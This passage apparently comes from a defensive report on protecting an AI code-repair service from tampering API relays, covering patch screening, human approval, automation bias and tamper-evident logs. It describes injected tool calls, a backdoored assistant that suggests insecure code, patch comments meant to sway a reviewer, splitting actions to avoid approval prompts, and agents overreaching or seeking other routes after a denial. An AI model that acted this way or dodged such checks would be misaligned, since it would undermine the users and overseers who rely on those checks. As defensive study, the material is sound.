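On this reading, VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products, missed all 700 samples. Antivirus products rely heavily on recognising known malware, and this code was new. A working malicious tool cost one to four cents on average to produce with the commercial models tested, so an attacker could afford to generate many variants until one passed.

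Combining the scanners reduced the misses to 19% on average over these seven behaviours. However, a combination that raises an alarm whenever any scanner does also repeats every scanner's false alarms. Detection also varied widely between behaviours. The combined scanner caught nearly all the tools that sent files to a server but missed two-thirds of those that extracted data locally.

Insecure patches are a different problem from malicious tools because a patch that removes a password check may contain no malicious code, and a rule cannot match a line that isn't there. The repair service lacks the provider's original response, but it has the customer's code from before the repair. It can run the analyser on both versions and look only at new findings, and it can flag any edit that removes a call to a security function. Luo and colleagues expect a monitor that inspects edits to catch some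 altered code, but they expect it to need tuning for each project and to offer no certainty.

A language model can look for problems that nobody wrote a rule for. But the reviewers in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* missed many injected tool calls and never examined file edits, so it is unknown how well they would judge a finished patch. In one session the study describes, a command downloaded and ran a remote script without triggering any review. A platform should confirm that its screen runs on every kind of output it is meant to cover.

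### A screen for the repair service

The repair service could combine these checks as follows:

1. Before each tool call, check its format and compare it with a list of known bad patterns. Refuse the call if the check fails or crashes.
2. After the last tool call, run the customer's original tests and the service's own security tests on the patch.
3. Run a static analyser on the code from before and after the repair, and keep the findings that are new.
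4. Send the patch to a model reviewer if it touches sensitive code or if an earlier step found a problem.
5. Write the factual part of the explanation from the service's own records, such as which files changed and which tests passed. Hold back any text from the model that contains a link, a command or advice to change a setting.

Step 4 saves money by sending only a small share of patches to the model reviewer, but the reviewer cannot catch problems in patches that the earlier steps don't send it. The service should therefore also send it a random sample of the remaining patches.

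#### Keeping the reviewer independent

The reviewer needs its own connection to a provider, with a separate key, because the coding agents' built-in reviews failed when they went through the relay. The engineer should confirm which address this connection actually uses, as with the main connection.

Using a reviewer model from another provider also helps if the first model has a backdoor, since the second is less likely to share it. The service should give the reviewer the customer's original request and the files from its own sandbox, rather than the first model's account of what it changed. The patch might contain a comment telling the reviewer to approve it, so the reviewer should have no tools and return only a verdict in a fixed format. The service should treat any other answer as a flag.

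#### What to do with a flag

The service could repeat every flagged repair over a direct connection and screen the new patch, so nobody would need to decide whether each flag is real. At the rates assumed for finished patches, this would add about 3,400 repairs a month, or 7% more work. The direct connection would rule out the relay as a cause, and many false alarms might disappear on the second attempt. If the new patch raises the same flag, the cause may be the model, the customer's project or the screen itself, and somebody should investigate.

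The service should test its screen on its own work before relying on these figures. An engineer could take several hundred past patches, introduce known weaknesses into copies of them, and count how many originals and how many copies the screen flags. The resulting rates would replace the 89% and 6.7% in the calculation, although they would still provide little evidence of how well the screen catches weaknesses the engineer had not thought to introduce.

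## Asking a person to approve or review

If a patch raises the same flag after the repair service has redone the work over a direct connection, a person has to look at it. People can also be involved earlier or later. What their approval establishes depends on which of three tasks they were doing.

| Task | What the person usually sees | What they could check it against | What their consent supports |
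|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action before it runs | A command, often on one line | The user's request, the platform's policy, a preview of the effects | The effect claim, for that one action |
| Reviewing a finished patch | The changed lines and an explanation | The original code, the bug report, tests from the platform's own sandbox | That this patch has no flaw the reviewer recognised |
| Auditing a sample afterwards | Stored requests, responses and decisions | Provider records, or a repeat over a direct connection | An estimate of how often visible faults occur |

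As with automatic screening, judging a response by its content cannot establish the identity or transit claim.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's manual mode asks users to approve commands one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%.

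A careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If 999 of every 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. Testing whether reviewers read the approval prompts requires showing them a command they should refuse.

Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is called *approval fatigue*. People who answer many prompts stop examining them.

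The testers had no stake in the code, which may have made them less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also published the figures to support its upcoming switch to an automatic classifier as the default, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison did not cover a hostile relay. In the SIDEL tests, the agents' native permission modes blocked none of the calls that a relay injected.

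Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and Liu and colleagues found that 401 of 440 sessions on their decoy relays were auto-approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A platform therefore shouldn't treat a long history of approvals as evidence that a kind of action is safe.

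#### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

People reject some unrequested actions more often than others. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of this overreach. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time.

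These participants refused about 60% of the actions they should have refused, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and more than a third of the actions were overreach.

Another 35 participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They allowed more overreach than the first group but reported a similar sense of control. How safe users feel is evidently a poor measure of how well a permission system protects them.

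The first group spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, approving the repair service's million monthly tool calls would take about 2,200 hours a month.

### What an approval prompt leaves out

Even an attentive person can only judge what the prompt shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Products use more informative displays mainly for file edits and plans.

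*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains, so someone who approves it without reading the script does not know what they have allowed.

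An agent can also avoid asking for approval by keeping each action below the threshold that triggers a prompt. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attack that split one payment into many small ones succeeded every time when the policy allowed small payments without a prompt, but failed every time once the policy limited the total. The paper also warns against letting an agent skip a prompt by claiming that the user asked for the action.

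### How many flaws reviewers find in code

A reviewer of a finished patch has more time and more context, but still misses a lot. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 participants, most of them working software engineers, to review a 160-line Java change containing two planted vulnerabilities. One wrote users' passwords to an error log. The other protected passwords with MD5, a hash function that attackers can break. The participants received different instructions:

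| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference, but the checklists added no statistically significant benefit. The one person who found the logged password without being prompted worked at a bank that warned its staff about that mistake. Others said they had focused on the structure of the code, lacked the knowledge or assumed that somebody else would check security.

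The repair service could easily apply this finding by telling its reviewers what to look for. It should still expect them to miss about half of the flaws, and perhaps more when the flaws are less well known than these two.

#### When a model wrote the code

Developers who work with an AI assistant often review its code as they go. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One noticed that the code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anybody could edit another person's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were further problems.

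*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) tested a backdoor in a study of 30 professional developers. Some of them unknowingly used an assistant that the researchers had trained to suggest insecure code. Of the ten who used it to generate whole snippets, nine kept its fixed encryption key, eight its weak encryption mode, nine its vulnerable database query and seven its unsafe system command. Two of the four security specialists in that group kept all four flaws. Among ten developers whose assistant only completed lines, three or four kept each flaw.

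The model was small and is now old, and the developers were finishing a task rather than doing a security review. Nine of the ten people with no assistant also wrote a vulnerable database query, so the assistant was not the only cause. But it let an attacker choose mistakes that developers might have made anyway.

People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether code is secure. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

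### Automation bias and rare faults

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The best measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after being shown suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and gave wrong advice in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the results don't measure error rates in a real clinic.

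The absence of an alert can also mislead people. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. But when the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no alerts. A reviewer at the repair service who sees "all automatic checks passed" could similarly become less careful.

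*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome, while the other four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. This is a good reason to choose reviewers who know the code. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check, so even these reviewers may defer to it when a patch is long.

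Tampered patches may also be so rare that reviewers stop expecting them. In the running example, one patch in 500 (0.2%) has been tampered with. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment in which observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Reading code is different from searching an image, but rarity probably affects it too.

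### A fluent explanation is weak evidence

Reviewers often rely on the explanation that arrives with an action. To see how much that explanation is worth, compare how likely it would be in each case:

odds(tampered | explanation) = odds(tampered) × P(explanation | tampered) / P(explanation | genuine)

When a relay has the genuine model rewrite the prose, as in Luo and colleagues' attack, a tampered response is about as likely as a genuine one to come with a convincing explanation. Reading the explanation should therefore leave the reviewer about as suspicious as before.

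An explanation can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 participants difficult questions and a model's answers. When the answer was wrong, 78.2% agreed with it if it came alone, 82.8% if it came with an explanation, 68.2% if it came with links to sources, and 76.9% if it came with both.

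In Kim and colleagues' study, links to sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Those sources were real and mostly accurate, but someone who alters a response can also choose its links, so the reviewer's evidence must come from outside the response.

A human reviewer at the repair service needs the same independent material as the model reviewer, plus a computed list of changes, the test results and any new warnings from the code analyser.

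Anthropic took a similar approach with its automatic classifier, which reads the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's prose. This was meant to keep the prose from swaying the classifier towards a bad decision. Anthropic found that including the prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions the user had not authorised.

### Stacking a gate and a reviewer

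Platforms combine controls because no single one catches everything. Suppose an automatic gate misses 60% of tampered calls, a human reviewer misses 50%, and a call runs only if both let it through. The combined miss rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% only if the misses are independent.

In general, the share that gets through is the gate's miss rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate on the calls that the gate let through. If the separate rates are g and r, that share must lie between two limits:

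max(0, g + r − 1) ≤ share getting through ≤ min(g, r)

Out of 100 tampered calls, the gate lets through 60 and the reviewer would catch 50. The result depends on how many of those 50 are among the 60:

| How the misses overlap | Let through by the gate | Of those, caught by the reviewer | Get through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Independent | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| As much as possible | 60 | 10 | 50 |

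In the worst case, the gate has already stopped 40 of the 50 calls the reviewer catches. This can easily happen when both rely on the same signs, such as a strange download address, and both miss a bug in an ordinary source file.

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, both would have missed about 100. The published counts imply that the testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 that the classifier missed, so both missed 110. Adding a person to the classifier would have reduced the misses from 11.0% to 10.4%.

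The limits of 10% and 50% also depend on the reviewer working as carefully behind a gate as alone. If knowing about the gate raised the reviewer's miss rate to 70%, the combined miss rate would be 42% if their misses were independent, and the possible range would be 30% to 60%.

If the reviewer sees only the calls that the gate blocked and may release them, the result can be worse than having no reviewer. The 60 tampered calls that the gate missed run without review. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the gate's, the reviewer also releases 20 of the 40 blocked calls, so 80 of the 100 tampered calls get through instead of 60.

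### What reviewers are good for

Human review is still worth having. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that OWASP considers secure code review probably the most effective way to find security bugs early in development. The two security engineers who tried out Braz and colleagues' task each found both vulnerabilities. Users of Claude Code refuse 3% of individual prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They are clearly reading the plans, though they may be rejecting them over taste rather than safety.

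A person can also recognise that an action makes no sense for this customer, even if no rule forbids it. If the prompt appears in the platform's own interface, a relay cannot answer it for the person. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

The evidence therefore favours asking a few well-informed people a few specific questions over showing everyone a command line hundreds of times a day.

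### A procedure for the repair service

1. Let the gate and the sandbox decide on ordinary tool calls without a person.
2. Reserve approval for a few actions that have serious consequences and that the software can hold until somebody decides. Delivering a flagged patch qualifies, because the service can still discard it at no cost.
3. Have the platform's own software describe the effect, including whether anybody could undo it. Show the model's explanation only after the reviewer has recorded a first verdict.
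4. Ask a specific question, such as "Does this change weaken a check on who may log in?"
5. Tie the approval to a hash of the exact patch, and ask again if anything changes.
6. Discard the patch if nobody answers. Apply a refusal to the effect as well as to the particular command, because agents often look for another route after a denial.
7. Record who decided, what they saw, what they checked it against and why.

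If the service reviewed only flagged patches that touch sensitive code, it would review roughly 340 to 420 a month at the rates assumed earlier. At ten minutes each, that would take about 60 to 70 hours.

In step 7, a useful reason would be "the customer asked for this change, and the wrong-password test still passes". An auditor can check that later, but can't check "looks fine". Having to answer for a decision may improve it. *Check the box!* reports that pilots in flight simulators showed less automation bias when they were responsible for the accuracy of their decisions. Telling people about the bias and urging them to verify also helped, but crews of two were as prone to it as single pilots. A second approver adds no protection if one attacker controls both accounts, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

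#### Planting known faults

Engineers can also use the deliberately weakened patches that they use to test the screen to measure how much the reviewers catch, a method known as seeded-fault testing. An engineer mixes these patches into the reviewers' ordinary work. The delivery software keeps a list of them that the reviewers cannot see, and never sends one to a customer, even if a reviewer approves it.

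If reviewers catch 46 of 100 planted faults, their detection rate on faults of that kind is probably between 37% and 56%. The service can use the 46% rate to estimate how many real faults they missed. If they found three, the estimated total is 3 / 0.46, or between six and seven, so they probably missed three or four. This estimate is very rough with so few real faults. It also assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, and a clever attacker's would be harder. The engineer should plant some faults that the gate and the screen let through, because those are the ones the reviewer needs to catch.

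Planting faults may not make reviewers more alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted ways to stop people missing rare targets. The only one that worked, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. The service should therefore plant faults mainly to measure how often reviewers catch them, and should not rely on them to keep reviewers alert.

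#### Choosing a sample to audit

Patches that nobody flagged still need an occasional look. If an auditor picks 500 of the month's 50,000 patches at random, the sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one of the 100 tampered ones (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the auditor recognises half of the tampered patches they examine, the chance of finding any falls to 39%. Auditing 3,000 patches would raise that chance to about 95% but take six times the work. An audit of 500 can still reveal a common fault, such as the model leaving out input checks in one patch out of 50.

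## Keeping logs that can serve as evidence

An auditor can examine last month's patches only if the repair service kept the requests, responses and decisions behind them. Someone who discovers a tampered patch also needs those records to find out which relay delivered it and which other customers that relay served. An *evidence log* stores these records so that later changes are detectable.

### What to record and where

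| Record | Which program writes it | What it can help settle |
|---|---|---|
| The request as sent | Client process | Whether the platform itself asked for the harmful change |
| The response as received, with a hash of its raw bytes | Client process | What arrived, before any parsing |
| Relay address, TLS details and time | Client process | Which relay delivered the response |
| Model label | Client process, copied from the response | Which model the relay or provider claimed to use |
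| Decision and policy version | Gate | Which rule permitted the call |
| Approver, the material they saw and the patch's hash | Review system | Who released which patch |
| Executed action and its result | Sandbox | What the call did |

All the entries for one call should carry the same identifier, so that an investigator can match them. They should also include the call's arguments. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) criticises a draft internet standard whose minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. In the repair service, such a log would show a call to edit_file without showing which file changed.

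The gate, sandbox and review system should write their own log entries because a malicious client library could log a false copy of a response. None of them should be able to delete entries. In October's attack on LiteLLM, the attacker deleted workflow records, which, according to Help Net Security, limited the logs available to investigators.

### From 1.26 KB to 1.26 GB

In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues tested a log of this kind alongside their allowlist and anomaly screen. The log records the request, the response, the relay's address, TLS details and a hash of the raw response. It blocks nothing, so it is useful only in an audit, where it can show which sessions and credentials passed through a suspect relay.

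Each entry takes about 1.26 KB, so a million calls a month would add about 1.26 GB to the log, which is cheap to store. The repair service would probably need much more space, because the figure comes from synthetic tests and real coding requests can contain whole files. If requests averaged 100 KB, a month's log would take about 100 GB. Much of this would be repetition, since each request in a session usually includes the earlier turns. The service could save space by storing each file once and referring to it by its hash.

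### Three entries in a hash chain

A hash chain links each entry to the one before it, much as AEX links the pieces of a streamed response. If rᵢ is the record in entry i, and H and ‖ again stand for hashing and joining, the entry's hash is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ rᵢ)

The chain starts from a fixed value h₀. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization service for agents that puts each record into a standard form before hashing it with SHA-256. The firewall by Yuan and colleagues also signs its entries.

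Suppose the repair service has logged three events:

| Entry | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate permits an edit to the login code | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ 1 ‖ r₁) |
| 2 | The screen flags the finished patch | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ 2 ‖ r₂) |
| 3 | An employee releases the patch anyway | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ 3 ‖ r₃) |

The employee later changes entry 2 to "the screen finds no problem". A verifier recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets a value different from the stored h₂. If the employee also replaces h₂ with the new value, entry 3 fails the check, because h₃ depends on the old h₂. But if the employee can write to the whole log, they can recompute h₃ too, and the chain is valid again.

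Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If the employee deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still have correct hashes, and nothing in them shows that a third entry existed. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs with a similar log, notes that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain.

The service can detect both changes if it has already sent a copy of the entry count, 3, and the latest hash, h₃, to a place the employee cannot alter. This copy is called an external anchor. The shortened log has only two entries, and the rewritten log ends in a hash other than h₃.

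*aiAuthZ* suggests keeping the anchor in storage that prevents overwriting or in a public transparency log. Using a separate account at the same company may stop one dishonest employee, but a customer in a dispute with the company has reason to want someone outside it to hold the anchor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about append-only logs in general and proposes anchoring on a blockchain. Any independent party that reliably keeps the hash would also work.

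Anchors protect only the entries made before them. If the service sends one every hour, somebody could still rewrite up to the last hour of entries, or about 1,400 calls at the average rate. It would make sense to send an extra anchor before delivering any flagged patch.

### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

A Merkle tree makes it easier to prove that a large log contains a particular entry. The operator hashes every entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is included, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root. For a million entries, this takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A customer could check the entries for its own repair without receiving anybody else's.

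The operator can also produce a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses these proofs, and the *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (2026) adapts the design to agents.

An operator could still show different logs to different people. To prevent this, another draft, submitted to the internet standards body IETF, includes witnesses independent of the operator. A witness typically keeps the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking the consistency proof. If a customer accepts only roots that several independent witnesses have signed, the operator would need those witnesses' help to show that customer a false history. Neither draft has been adopted as a standard.

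### What an intact log leaves open

If a log matches an outside anchor, nobody has changed the anchored entries since the service sent the anchor. But the entries may have been false when the service wrote them. For example, if a relay changed a tool call on the way back, the log records the altered call. A stored label of "GPT-6 Astra" shows only what the response's model field contained. If the provider signs its responses, the service should also store the signatures so an auditor can check them later.

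The log may also be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines hash chains, Merkle trees and blockchain anchors, but explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed case in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that wasn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account.

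Zhao and colleagues also prove that better signatures cannot solve this. In their model, the party under audit writes its own log and may leave out actions but never invents them. If every action in one month follows the policy, and another month is identical except for one forbidden action that the party leaves out, both months produce the same log. A rule that uses only the log must therefore give both months the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second month, so a rule that is never wrong cannot return it for either. Anchoring the log externally does not help, because the missing action was never recorded.

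A second record that the audited party does not write can reveal omissions from that party's own log. Zhao and colleagues cite a preprint called *Hearsay*, in which a hash chain over an agent program's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28.

#### Deciding in advance what would settle a claim

Zhao and colleagues recommend deciding four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, the repair service might claim that in October, under version 3 of its policy, a reviewer approved every flagged patch before delivery. To support that claim, it would need the screen's flags, the review system's approvals and a delivery log kept by another team.

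If the approval log is complete, a single flagged patch delivered without a recorded approval would refute the claim. Confirming the claim takes more work, because the auditor must match every delivery to its screening result and, if the patch was flagged, to an earlier approval. If the service has lost a day of approvals, the auditor should report that day's flagged patches as undecidable, because a missing record does not show that nobody approved them.

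### Comparing the log with the provider's records

The provider could supply a second record of the model traffic. Its copy of a response would date from before the relay handled it, so comparing that copy with the logged one would test whether the response changed in transit.

| Platform's log | Provider's records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A response | The same response | The relay returned it unaltered |
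| A response | A different response to the same request | Something changed it on the way back |
| A request | No matching request | The relay altered it, answered from a cache or used another account |
| No request | A request under the platform's key | Somebody else has the key, or the platform's log is incomplete |

As with signatures, both sides need to put the data into the same standard form first. Even a perfect match would not test the identity claim.

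The repair service could fetch the provider's records over a direct connection and make the comparison before delivering each patch. This would be too late to stop a tool call in the sandbox, but it could stop an altered edit from reaching the customer.

The records may be difficult to get. When a relay uses one of its own provider accounts, like the relays Xie and colleagues describe, the records belong to the relay's operator, who could edit them, so a copy from the operator would not be independent evidence. Even when the platform owns the account, it cannot detect a changed argument from usage totals. It needs the full response or a hash of it, so before signing a contract it should ask whether it can retrieve individual responses and for how long. If the provider agrees to store no customer data, the platform cannot make the comparison unless the provider keeps hashes.

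Provider records can also leave the path unclear, as they did when Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own keys.

### Secrets in the log

A log of full requests and responses contains most of what a dishonest relay would want to steal. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) warns that coding tools' session logs include any credentials the tools have read from configuration files. LiteLLM reported in March that when a custom safety check returned the whole request, the software could log the request's authorization headers in plaintext. This exposed API keys to administrators through the spending logs and to anyone with access to the monitoring data.

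The repair service could reduce the risk as follows:

1. Remove authorization headers, known keys and anything in a recognisable credential format before writing the entry.
2. Encrypt the remaining content and restrict who can decrypt it.
3. Put a keyed hash of the content in the chain. Somebody could recover a short password from an ordinary hash by trying likely values.
4. When the retention period ends, erase the encrypted content but keep the entry and its hash, and log the erasure.

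*aiAuthZ* uses a similar form of erasure. An auditor can still verify its chain because the hashes cover digests of the content rather than the encrypted content. The auditor can see that the gate refused a call on a certain date, but can no longer read the call.

Redaction code needs testing too. In September, a LiteLLM update passed records of failed requests through a function that masks credentials. The function mishandled a record that referred back to itself, so the record roughly doubled in size with every retry. While one customer was also having database trouble, one of its LiteLLM processes grew to 61 GB of memory and its relays crashed repeatedly.

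The service's operators also have to decide what it should do when it cannot write to the log. Refusing tool calls until the log recovers avoids gaps, but turns a logging fault into an outage. For the repair service, a short outage is probably better than delivering patches that its operators cannot later account for.

### Logging duties in EU law

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems. According to The National Law Review, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such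 as machinery, toys and lifts.

Articles 19 and 26 of the Act as adopted in 2024 also require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. General code repair is probably not a high-risk use, but a product that used the same relay to rank job applicants probably would be.

Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Two standards on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, still awaited final approval in September 2026. The six-month minimum may also be too short for a service like this one. A customer could discover a missing password check a year after the repair, and a service that kept logs only for the legal minimum would have deleted the evidence by then.
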